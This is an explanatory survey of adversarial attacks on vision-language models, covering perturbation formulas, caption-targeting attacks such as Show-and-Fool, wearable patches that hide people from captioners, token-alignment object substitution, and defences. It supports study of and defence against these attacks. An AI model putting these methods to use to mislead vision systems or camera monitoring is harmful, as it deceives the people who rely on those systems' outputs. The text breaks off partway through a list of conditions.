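# Adversarial attacks on relations and reasoning in visual question answering and image captioning

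## How these systems work and how altered images mislead them

In visual question answering (VQA), a model gives a text answer to a question about an image. In image captioning, it describes an image in a sentence or so. Both tasks are now done by vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and produce either more text or a score for how well the two match. VLMs make mistakes on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can also cause mistakes by altering a picture in a way that would not change a person's judgement of it. The classic attack makes a model misidentify objects, so that it reports a toaster where there is a cup. Other attacks target how the model relates objects to each other, or the steps it takes to get from picture to answer.

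Most of this explanation uses one picture, which shows a cup on a table and a laptop beside the cup. A user asks a VLM "Where is the cup?" and then asks it for a caption.

### From picture to words

A VLM has a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language decoder, which turns those vectors and the user's prompt into words. Vo (2026) explains in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* that the usual encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each patch into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by learned weights to get a vector. Further layers then mix information between the patches (self-attention), so the vector for a patch on the base of the cup can end up carrying information about the table too. According to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought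 Reasoning* (2026), the open model InternVL3.5 cuts a 448-by-448-pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, which works out to 1,024 patches.

A small network between the encoder and decoder converts the patch vectors to the format that the decoder uses for words. In Qwen2.5-VL, one of Alibaba's open models, the converted vectors then sit in the decoder's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026), where a token is a word or a piece of one. In its successor, Qwen3-VL, the connecting network condenses each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token. The model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the decoder (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A change in the pixels can therefore reach the decoder through early, low-level features as well as late ones.

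The decoder writes its output one token at a time. For an image $x$, a prompt $q$ and an output $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, q).$$

To answer "Where is the cup?", the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects "On", appends it to the input, and repeats the calculation to get "the" and then "table". Captioning uses the same process with a different prompt and might produce "A cup on a table beside a laptop".

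A captioning model produces "on" and "beside" the same way it produces "cup", by predicting the next token. The words already written may influence that prediction as much as the picture does. After "A cup", a decoder with no image would probably still rate "on a table" highly, because cups in its training text tend to be on tables. This tendency to answer from word statistics without using the image is called a language prior. It complicates any attack on relations, because a model may keep producing "on" after the visual evidence for it is gone. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model got the relation from the picture.

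### Older models with detectors and attention maps

Models from before about 2020 often had an explicit stage for objects. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, built a design that won that year's VQA Challenge with 70.3% accuracy. An object detector first proposes boxes around the cup, the table, the laptop and whatever else stands out, and summarises each box $i$ as one vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers. The model then computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for each box from the question, or from the caption as written so far, and passes on the weighted average

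$$\hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Those weights can be drawn over the image as an attention map. For "Where is the cup?", most of the weight should ideally fall on the cup and the table. The captioning version writes word by word, as VLMs do. The question-answering version scores a fixed list of candidate answers, so its wrong answers can only come from that list. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) classifies other models of the period as spreading their attention over a uniform grid instead of detected objects.

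Anderson and colleagues trained the detector on Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 images labeled with objects, attributes and relationships, but they used only the object and attribute labels. The finished model had to learn any relation such as "on" later, from captions or from questions and answers.

Most VLMs from 2025 and 2026 no longer use a detector. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Google's Gemma 3 all pair a patch-based encoder with a language model. So does the older LLaVA-1.5, which *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes as connecting the encoder directly to the language model. Qwen3.5's developers trained it from the start on mixed text, images and video, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) it still has a vision encoder, and its position encoding preserves two-dimensional coordinates for the visual tokens. The decoder therefore has access to where things are.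 Training text also supplies information about relations. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team had a model rewrite web captions to cover spatial layout as well as objects.

The 2017 design produced a list of boxes, so one could check whether the detector had still found the cup. Current VLMs have no such list. Like the earlier design, they have attention weights, but these are spread over many layers, and no single place in the model records "cup" or "on". To find out what the model has detected, one has to ask it questions or examine its internal vectors.

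### Altering the picture

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model errs although a person would still judge the image the same way. The standard recipe reverses training. A model's loss is a number that measures how badly its output fits the correct output, and training adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to drive the loss up. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the bound written out, the attacker solves

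$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct output, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\delta$ the change to the image. The condition under the "max" is the pixel bound: no colour value of any pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice is 8/255, which on the usual scale from 0 to 255 allows a shift of eight.

To find $\delta$, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every colour value of every pixel, the gradient indicates whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest use of it, which is to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, all in one go:

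$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that this method was designed to be fast and does not look for the smallest change that works. The stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and bringing any value that has gone outside the bound back within it. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got very similar final losses. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better.

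To explain why such small shifts can matter, Goodfellow and colleagues use a model that just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$. Raising each input by $\varepsilon$ if its weight is positive, and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ if its weight is negative, increases the total by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, and a colour image 448 pixels square has about 600,000 inputs. Random noise of the same size does far less because its positive and negative effects cancel on average.

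For a VLM the loss runs over the whole output sentence. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, q)$$

and attack LLaVA-1.5 with it at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, on 500 images per dataset. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the model's CIDEr score (a measure of agreement with human captions) fell from 121.3 to 6.3. On the question set VQAv2 accuracy fell from 75.5% to 26.3%, and a stronger combination of attacks took it to zero.

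Those numbers show that an ordinary VLM is very easy to break, but not which words the attack changed. The loss adds up the errors on every word, so the attack can ruin "cup", "on" or "table", whichever is easiest. When Malik and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one whose training had included adversarial images, and repeated LLaVA's usual training, the COCO score under the same attack was 87.8. They conclude that the harm travels mainly through the vision encoder. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the attack damages objects or relations, because the encoder supplies both.

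An adversarial patch follows a different rule. The attacker leaves most of the image untouched and has a free hand inside a small region, which anyone can see. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Patches with Visual Relations*, write it as

$$x_{adv} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \delta.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The formula leaves the image unchanged outside the patch and replaces the pixels inside it with $\delta$, rather than adding $\delta$ to them. Brown and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch*, with patches that one can print, place in any scene and photograph. These patches made image classifiers ignore the other items in the scene and report the class the attacker had chosen. Patches raise two difficulties when the target is a relation,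 such as a cup on a table. A patch that draws a model's attention away from everything else also draws it away from the cup and the table themselves. And a patch that covers the spot where the cup meets the table removes the evidence for "on", as a plain grey square would.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, such as "on the floor", "in the sink" or gibberish. A targeted attack tries to produce one specific output, such as "The cup is under the table", by minimising the loss on that sentence instead of maximising the loss on the true one. Targeted attacks are usually harder. Malik and colleagues ran their targeted attack for 10,000 steps and the basic untargeted one for 100.

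Everything so far assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities, classifying 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, 4 as something in between and 9 as mixed.

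An attacker without access to a model's gradients can make an adversarial example on another model and transfer it. Goodfellow and colleagues noted early on that different classifiers often misclassify the same altered image. Jain and colleagues report that Dong and others later optimised images against vision encoders they had access to, and that Google's Bard then described those images wrongly. Transfer may be easier between VLMs because many start from the same few public encoders, but a shared starting point doesn't guarantee it. Qwen3-VL, for example, starts from the public encoder SigLIP-2 and trains it further, so its weights differ from those of the public version. Attacks can also transfer between tasks, as when Ma and colleagues trained a patch on a model that generates scene graphs and pasted it onto pictures for a captioning model.

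### The picture as a scene graph

A scene graph describes an image with objects as nodes and relations as labelled edges. For an image of a cup and a laptop side by side on a table, the nodes are cup, laptop and table. Edges labelled "on" run from cup to table and from laptop to table, and an edge labelled "beside" runs from cup to laptop. The label on an edge is the predicate, and an edge together with its two nodes is a triplet, such as cup-on-table. Edges have a direction, so table-on-cup is a different triplet, and it is false for this image.

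A scene-graph generator produces such a graph from pixels. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, an object detection module first locates the objects and gives each one a probability for every object label. A predicate classification module then gives each ordered pair of objects (three objects make six pairs) a probability for every predicate. For the pair (cup, table), the module might put most of its probability on "on" and a little on "beside", and the generator reports the most likely predicate. Researchers usually score the result with Recall@K, the share of annotated triplets that appear among the generator's K most confident triplets.

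However, the two stages can influence each other. *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that revises its guesses about objects and relations several times, using each to update the other. The survey *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) covers many later variants. This approach improves accuracy, since a vague shape standing on a table beside a laptop is more likely to be a cup. But an attack that targets only the label "cup" can also change the predicate.

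The VLMs described above contain no scene graph. Researchers use scene graphs to record what is true of an image, and some attackers use a scene graph generator as a substitute for whatever a VLM computes about relations. Only experiments can show how well the substitute works.

Suppose someone alters the picture, asks where the cup is, and the model answers "Under the table". The model may have failed to recognize the objects, to identify the relation between them, or to reason from that relation to the answer. If it can no longer make out a table, "under the table" is a guess from word statistics, and the attack was in effect one on recognition. If it still names the cup and the table correctly when asked, but puts the cup under the table, it has the relation wrong, which is the test for a relation attack. A reasoning failure shows up only with a question that needs an inference, such as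 whether the cup would fall if someone took the table away. A model might correctly report that the cup is on the table and still answer that it wouldn't fall.

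## Attacks that replace a label, a keyword or a whole caption

A recognition attack changes which objects a model reports. For the picture of the cup, the caption might become "A toaster on a table beside a laptop". An attacker can also replace the whole caption with an unrelated one, such as "A man riding a wave". Either caption may contain wrong relations, but only because the objects are wrong, so neither attack counts as a relation attack.

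### Show-and-Fool

In 2017, a typical captioning model paired a convolutional network (CNN), which condensed the picture into a vector, with a recurrent network that wrote the caption word by word. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, attacked one such model, Show-and-Tell. They called their method Show-and-Fool and believed it was the first attack on a captioning model. It solves

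$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\ell(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the caption is from the attacker's goal and the second term adds up the squared changes to all the colour values. This formula has no hard limit on any single pixel. Instead, the attacker searches for a value of $c$ just large enough for the attack to work.

At each position $t$, the decoder gives every word $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_t^{(k)}$, which it then converts to a probability. For a target caption $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the loss compares these scores directly:

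$$\ell_{\text{caption}} = \sum_{t} \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq s_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(s_t)}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the target is "A cup under a table". At the third word, the difference inside the braces is the score of the best rival, probably "on", minus the score of "under". Minimising this difference raises the score of "under" relative to its best rival. Once "under" leads by the margin $\kappa$, this term no longer affects the optimisation, which continues on the terms for the other words.

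This loss doesn't favour objects over relations, so an attacker could use it with a target that differs from the true caption only in a preposition. For each of 1,000 COCO images, Chen and colleagues instead used as the target a caption the model had written for another, randomly chosen image, which guaranteed that the model could produce it. They counted an attack as successful only when the new caption matched the target word for word, and 95.8% succeeded. In one example, the caption for an image of a stop sign beside a road became "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The objects and their relation changed together, so the 95.8% measures control over the whole sentence.

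The keyword version asks only that certain words appear somewhere in the caption. For keywords $K_1, \dots, K_M$, its loss takes the best position for each one:

$$\ell_{\text{keyword}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_{t} \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\Big\}.$$

This creates two problems. The decoder needs the preceding words to score the next one, but the attacker no longer has a complete sentence to supply. Chen and colleagues therefore supply the original caption at first and replace it with the model's current caption every five steps. Two keywords can also compete for the same position, as "dog" and "cat" would after "A". When one keyword already has the highest score at a position, the method adds a large penalty for the other keywords there. Success rates were 97.1% with one keyword, 97.5% with two and 96.0% with three.

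Chen and colleagues drew the keywords only from nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so a verb such as "riding" could be a target but "on" could not. An attack aimed only at objects can still add a new relation to the caption. One of their examples starts from a cake on a table and uses the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee". The resulting caption was "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". The decoder supplied "playing with", presumably because dogs and frisbees often appear together that way in its training captions.

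Chen and colleagues also attacked the CNN on its own. They used two standard attacks on 800 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to change the CNN's label to a chosen one. Both attacks succeeded every time. But when Show-and-Tell captioned the altered images, only 34.5% of the captions for one attack and 22.4% for the other contained the target label or a broader term for it. An attack on one component may not carry through to the output that depends on it.

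The attack could transfer to another model. Chen and colleagues passed altered images to Show-Attend-and-Tell, a similar model with an attention mechanism, and compared its captions with the targets using METEOR, a measure of sentence similarity. The best setting scored 0.232, fairly close to the 0.300 that the two models' captions of the same unaltered images scored against each other. However, the average distortion was about ten times that of the main experiment.

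### Regions, attention and modules

Show-and-Tell had little internal structure, so its failure did not show whether a model that first locates objects, or builds a procedure for each question, would resist attacks better. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested this on three models in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017, published at the CVPR conference in 2018).

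The first was DenseCap, which proposes 1,000 regions in an image, ranks them by confidence and writes a short caption for each. Xu and colleagues wanted to change the captions without moving the regions. They paired the correct regions with the attacker's caption, treated these pairs as the right answers, and altered the pixels to lower DenseCap's ordinary training loss. An added term kept the altered image close to the original. They tried five target captions on each of 1,000 images, and 17 of the 5,000 attacks failed.

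However, the criterion for success was fairly loose. An attack succeeded if any of the five highest-ranked captions resembled the target, with a METEOR score above 0.15. Under a stricter criterion, which required the top caption to match the target exactly, the attack succeeded more than half the time for three of the five targets. In one example, DenseCap still drew boxes around the plates in a picture but captioned them "a window on a building". The model had found the objects but misnamed them, so this was still a recognition attack.

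The other two models answered questions. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, uses attention to weight parts of the image. N2NMN is modular: it predicts a separate network layout for each question, a design meant for questions that take several steps of reasoning. For a target answer $a^*$ and the model's current answer $a$, Xu and colleagues minimised

$$L(a^*) + \lambda_1 \mathbf{1}[a \neq a^*]\,\big(\tau - L(a)\big) + \lambda_2 \max\{0,\; d - B + \mu\}.$$

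Here $L$ is the model's loss on an answer, $d$ is the distance between the original and altered pictures, $B$ is the limit on that distance, and $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$, $\tau$ and $\mu$ are constants. The first term makes the target more likely. The second makes the model's current top answer less likely if it is wrong, and drops out once the target ranks first. The third penalises the distance only near or beyond the limit. That limit was a root-mean-square change of 20 per colour value, which makes sense only on the 0–255 scale and is loose by current standards.

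The attack succeeded against both models in all 100 hand-picked cases with plausible target answers. It also succeeded about 95% of the time against each model on 30,000 combinations of five images with 6,000 question-answer pairs. N2NMN gave the target answers lower probabilities than MCB did, so its design may have helped slightly, but it still gave the wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues also drew attention maps for three pictures before and after the attack. In one, both models attended to a stop sign before the attack. Afterwards they attended to a street sign and answered that the traffic sign was a one-way sign. In another, attention moved from rail tracks to windows that looked like those of a bus. The loss had no attention term, so the shifts were a by-product of forcing the answer. Three pictures are too few to show how often this happens, and the maps don't prove that the shifts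 caused the errors.

The attacks mostly failed when the target answer didn't fit the question. Xu and colleagues couldn't get MCB to answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?". The attack did disrupt the model's prediction, leaving "yes" as the top answer with a probability of 4.2%. Across a set of such mismatched pairs, the success rate fell to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the language prior, which also helps explain the later results on relations. The models had learned which answers go with which questions, and changing the image couldn't override that. A separate test with ten question-answer pairs and 5,000 images supports this explanation. Nine pairs worked on every image, and the tenth worked on none. For N2NMN, the pair that failed was "Who manufactured this plane?" and "japan".

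This suggests that "under the table" is a feasible target answer for "Where is the cup?", while "partly" probably isn't. Structure may have given so little protection because the attacker could compute gradients through the attention and the modules as well as the CNN, and so optimise against all of them at once. Xu and colleagues didn't report relational questions separately, so their results show that a model built for reasoning can be made to give a chosen answer, but not whether the attack worked by disrupting how the model handles relations.

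### A patch that can be worn

The attacks described so far add faint noise tailored to a single picture. An intruder can't use them to make a security camera log the wrong description, because the camera takes the picture. *CAPatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a printed patch that works on scenes it wasn't trained on. The patch is designed either to replace the whole caption or to hide keywords, in this case eleven words for people, such as "man" and "girl".

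They first tried patches that fool only the image classifier inside a captioning model. A patch for "bird" put a bird in 32.1% of captions and one for "bus" put a bus in 40.4%, but words for people disappeared only about 11% of the time. The resulting captions could also be absurd. For example, "A horse is eating grass in a field" became "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass", which keeps the verb but changes its object.

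CAPatch therefore combines several losses. One uses Show-and-Fool's comparison of word scores. Another makes the captioning model's object detector, if it has one, draw more boxes around the patch, since a region without a box never reaches the decoder. A third increases attention on the patch only while the decoder writes content words such as nouns and verbs. Zhang and colleagues left out prepositions and other function words because the decoder predicts these more from the preceding words than from the picture. With too much attention on the patch, the target "A bird is flying over a body of water" came out as "A bird is flying over a bird".

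In digital tests, the patch measured 150 by 150 pixels in an image 600 pixels square, or about 6% of its area. It replaced the caption in 88.9% and 84.8% of cases on two models with plain CNN encoders, and in 65.3% on the detector-based design of Anderson and colleagues. Hiding people worked in 90.5%, 94.4% and 71.9% of cases, respectively. With a 100-pixel patch, tested on one of the six target captions, caption replacement on the same three models fell to between 16% and 51%.

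Zhang and colleagues then had four volunteers wear a printed version of the patch, 30 centimetres wide. In 1080p video, the attack replaced the caption in 94.5% of frames and hid the person in all of them. At 360p, it replaced the caption in only 2% to 35% of frames, depending on the volunteer, because the camera lost the patch's fine detail. When transferred between models with the same type of encoder, the attack succeeded on average 31.3% of the time at replacing captions and 70.1% at hiding people.

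*Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, AAAI 2026) extends printable patches to VLMs without needing gradients. The attacker adds small random changes to the patch, checks which ones bring the model's answer closer to the target, and updates the patch in their average direction. On LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, exact-match scores ranged from 84.5% to 90.1%. But the target was always "I don't know", so the attack replaced the answer without making the model identify a different object.

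### Object substitution in 2026

Forcing a VLM to output a chosen sentence also doesn't guarantee that the model has mistaken one object for another. It may give the forced answer to one question and still describe the original scene when asked something else. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tested for this directly in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. Their method, TokRA, alters a source picture, say of a dog, until each of its visual tokens resembles the token at the same position in a target picture, say of a cat. For Qwen3-VL, it aligns all four sets of visual features that enter the decoder, and the loss doesn't use the text output.

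They then put four questions to the model in separate conversations. Three of them set the test for complete replacement: the model has to name the target as the main object, confirm that the target is present and deny that the source is. The fourth asks for a one-sentence description and doesn't count towards that test. A language model judged the answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't check its judgements against people's. The results on 469 image pairs, as percentages, were:

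| Pixel bound | Qwen3-VL: confirms target | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: confirms target | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0 | 8.7 | 38.8 | 6.8 |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 38.2 | 79.5 | 33.0 |
| 8/255 | 98.3 | 64.4 | 96.4 | 66.1 |

The gap between the columns is large. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL usually answered that there was a cat but often still reported the dog. An attack that instead optimised the text output levelled off at about 24% complete replacement, even at 16/255, mainly because the model still reported the source. With a third method at 16/255, the model answered that the source was absent in 31% of cases but named the target in only about 0.5%. A single question would not have shown that an attack can succeed at removing one object or adding another without doing both.

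Zhang and colleagues also found outputs that mixed the two pictures, which they call semantic fusion. In one case that counted as complete replacement, Qwen3-VL described the target's tabby cat lying on the source's sunlit stone steps. The decoder had combined conflicting evidence into a coherent scene, with a relation between things from different photographs. None of the scored questions concerned relations, so the experiment didn't measure how often this happens.

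TokRA requires the model's weights, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether its images still work after compression or on other models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes a less demanding attack that needs only the vision encoder, which holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four models tested. The attack minimises the squared difference between the encoder's vectors for the altered picture and for the target picture. Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random targets and allowed changes of 0.05 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 13/255 to 51/255.

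Targeted attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision, 9% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 26% to 30% on FastVLM and 41% to 47% on Granite-Vision. Untargeted attacks, which only had to make the description wrong, succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5 highly robust to the targeted attack, but that may be premature, because a low score can just as easily result from a weak attack. Their attack ran for 50 steps and TokRA for 500, and TokRA did much better on a model from the Qwen2.5-VL family with smaller pixel changes. This comparison is rough because the image pairs and success tests also differ.

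### When the new label does not fit the scene

Swapping a single label can create a clash with the rest of the scene. Replacing the whole caption avoids this, because a caption such as "A man riding a wave" makes sense on its own, and only someone who looks at the picture will notice that it is wrong. If an attack turns a cup on a table beside a laptop into a toaster, the result is just about plausible, but if it turns the cup into a giraffe, the table and laptop make the change easy to spot. Some attacks, such as the later method Replace-then-Perturb, are designed to avoid this clash, and two defences check for it.

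Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, detect attacks by checking the output of an object detector. They divide the picture into a three-by-three grid and write each detected object as a "word" made of its label and grid cell, so that the words together form a sentence about the scene. They then hide each word in turn, and a language model trained on such sentences from normal pictures estimates how well the hidden word fits the rest. The lowest estimate is the picture's score, and a low score suggests an attack.

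Yin and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. It was between 0.84 and 0.89 for changed labels across two object detectors and two datasets. For hidden objects, it was 0.74 on the smaller dataset, PASCAL VOC, and only 0.55 on COCO, where pictures contain more objects and a missing one disturbs the scene less. The method also missed label swaps that suited the scene, such as a bus relabelled as a car.

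The "relationships" in the paper's title are only which objects occur together and roughly where. Yin and colleagues left out predicates such as "riding" because the models that predicted them were too unreliable even on unaltered pictures. If an attack made a captioning model write "under" instead of "on" while the detector still found the cup and the table in the same cells, this defence would receive the same input as it would without the attack.

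LogicDef does use predicates. In 2022, Yang, Kerce and Fekri, in *LOGICDEF*, considered an adversarial patch that makes a classifier label a train as a cat. The scene graph around the object still contains a door, a window and tracks, so a rule can recover the right label:

$$\text{Train}(X) \leftarrow \text{Has}(X,Y) \wedge \text{Door}(Y) \wedge \text{On}(X,Z) \wedge \text{Tracks}(Z).$$

Under one rule, an object that has a door and is on tracks is a train. The system learns such rules from scene graphs and adds 297 from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. It weights each rule by its precision, because rules this simple are sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues report that the defended classifier kept 97% of the accuracy it had without an attack, and that the ConceptNet rules alone gave 86% of the best performance. Users can also read the rule that triggered an alert.

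All of this depends on the rest of the graph being roughly right. Yang and colleagues assume that the object boxes are correct and that the attacker targets one label, so any damage to the other labels or relations is accidental. They use relations as evidence about objects, so an attacker who targeted the relations could remove the edge "on" between train and tracks, and the rule for a train would no longer apply. Common sense would not help much in checking the relations themselves, since a cup under a table is unusual but possible.

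### Training on adversarial images

Other defences try to stop the altered pixels from having an effect. In the CAPatch experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried compressing the picture, blurring it and reducing its colours. Strong settings weakened the patch somewhat but also worsened the captions of ordinary pictures. Two defences designed specifically against patches lowered the attack's success only slightly.

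Adversarial training, which adds altered images to a model's training data, has made more progress. In 2017, Xu and colleagues considered it the most promising approach, but noted that it had worked on handwritten digits and failed on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. By 2026, Malik and colleagues had put an adversarially trained encoder into LLaVA, a VLM that captions ordinary photographs, and recovered about 70% of the COCO score that the original model lost under attack.

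That figure comes from an untargeted attack. It is unknown whether such an encoder would also stop TokRA, because Zhang and colleagues tried their method only on the two Qwen models and on LLaVA-1.5, where it didn't converge. The COCO score also covers the whole sentence, so a model could regain most of it by naming the cup, the table and the laptop again while still putting the cup under the table.

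## What makes an attack an attack on reasoning

Papers on adversarial examples use the words "relation" and "reasoning" loosely. They may call an attack an attack on relations or reasoning because its loss contains a term for relations, because the model gives a wrong answer about a relation, or because the attack changed the computation the model uses to identify relations. The first is a claim about the attack's aim, the second about its effect and the third about its mechanism, and each needs its own evidence.

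### Aim, effect and mechanism

An attack has a relational aim if its loss contains a term for a relation or a reasoning step, which can be checked by reading the formula. It has a relational effect if the model misreports a relation but still names the objects correctly, which can be checked by querying the model. It has a relational mechanism if it changes the internal computation that produces the relation. To show that, researchers have to measure or edit the model's internal vectors.

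The aim doesn't guarantee the effect. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, present an attack called VT-Attack and name one of its three losses a "relation attack". The relations in question hold between visual tokens, not between objects. Wang and colleagues group the encoder's vectors for the clean picture into clusters, which tend to follow regions or objects. They then push each vector of the altered picture away from the centre of its old cluster:

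$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i D\big(E(x+\delta)_i,\; C_{k(i)}\big).$$

Here $E(x+\delta)_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$, $C_{k(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that patch originally belonged to, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. With this loss alone, at a bound of 8/255, 89.2% of captions from the VLM Otter were wrong. A companion loss that pushes each vector away from its own original value reached 88.4%, so the clusters made little difference. With all three losses combined, LLaVA's caption changed from "a dog laying on the ground" to "a person holding a cellphone". The new caption doesn't mention the dog, so this is a recognition failure regardless of the loss's name.

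Even when an attack's loss refers to relations between objects, the attack may not affect how a VQA or captioning model reasons about them. Ma and colleagues trained the VRAP patch on a scene-graph generator to target relations, but only the output of the VQA or captioning model can show whether the patch affects how that model handles them.

A wrong answer also does not show how the attack caused it. If an altered picture makes a model answer "under the table" while it still names the cup and the table, its internal vectors may no longer carry "on", or they may carry it in a form that the later steps fail to use. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, found that this difference exists even without an attacker. They tested ten encoders of the kind that scores how well a picture matches a caption, using clean photographs of two objects. Such models distinguish left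 from right at close to chance, but a simple linear readout could recover the correct side from each picture's summary vector, with scores of 0.77 to 0.99. The ordinary matching score did not use that information, and nine of the ten encoders stayed at chance even after a search through a million captions. The same error can also arise when the step that condenses the patch vectors into one summary vector discards the relation. An attacker could exploit either weakness and get the same wrong answer.

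Evidence for a mechanism comes from interventions. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. They made pairs of synthetic pictures in which two objects swap places, so that the correct answer to "Is X to the left or right of Y?" flips. They then copied the vectors for one group of tokens, at one layer, from one run into the other. If $a$ is the correct answer for the original picture and $b$ the correct answer after the swap, the model's preference is the difference between their scores,

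$$M = z(a) - z(b),$$

and the copied vectors have flipped the answer if $M$ turns negative. Copying all the visual tokens from the swapped picture did this in 62.9% of cases on LLaVA-1.6, 69.1% on InternVL3.5 and 51.2% on Pixtral, averaged over layers. The most effective place to intervene moved with depth, from the visual tokens to the words in the question that name the objects, and finally to the last token before the answer. Song and colleagues also shifted the vectors at those words along a direction that represents location, and the reported relation changed. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) lists earlier interventions with similar results, including one that flips left-right answers by editing the vectors at object words.

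These experiments used ordinary pictures. An equivalent test of an attack would copy vectors from the clean run into the attacked run and see which ones restore the correct relation. If the model had named the objects correctly throughout, and restoring only the location information brought back "on", that would be good evidence of a relational mechanism. Restoring every visual token would give much weaker evidence, because it undoes the whole attack.

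### A single relation or a chain of steps

"Reasoning" can mean judging a single relation, such as whether a cup is on a table, or taking several steps to reach an answer, such as deciding whether the cup would fall if the table were removed.

Researchers disagree about whether judging a single relation counts as reasoning. Song and colleagues call it "relative-position reasoning", with some reason, because a model has to find both objects and keep track of which one it is locating relative to the other. "Is the cup left of the laptop?" and "Is the laptop left of the cup?" have opposite answers. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) counts identifying objects and their spatial arrangement as perception, and says reasoning begins when the model selects and combines those facts to derive something. By that definition, a model that wrongly says the cup is under the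 table has failed at perception.

"Reasoning" can refer to a single relation or a chain of steps, as long as a paper specifies which one it targets, because the two require different evidence. For a single relation, it's enough to ask the model about the objects and the relation. For a chain, the paper has to show that the model had the relevant facts right and still reached the wrong conclusion. The stop-reasoning attack, for example, targets the steps that a VLM writes before its answer. If an attack instead corrupts a fact at the start, every later step may be sound even though the answer is wrong.

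A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty steps. *Do You See Me* (2025) reports a manual review of responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the responses with a correct final answer, 29.0% contained errors of visual perception, and only 54.8% were free of all errors. An attack could therefore damage the steps without changing the answer, and a test that scores only answers would miss it.

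### Conditions for a relation attack

An attack on a picture is a relation attack if it meets three conditions:

1. A person would judge the scene in the altered picture as before.
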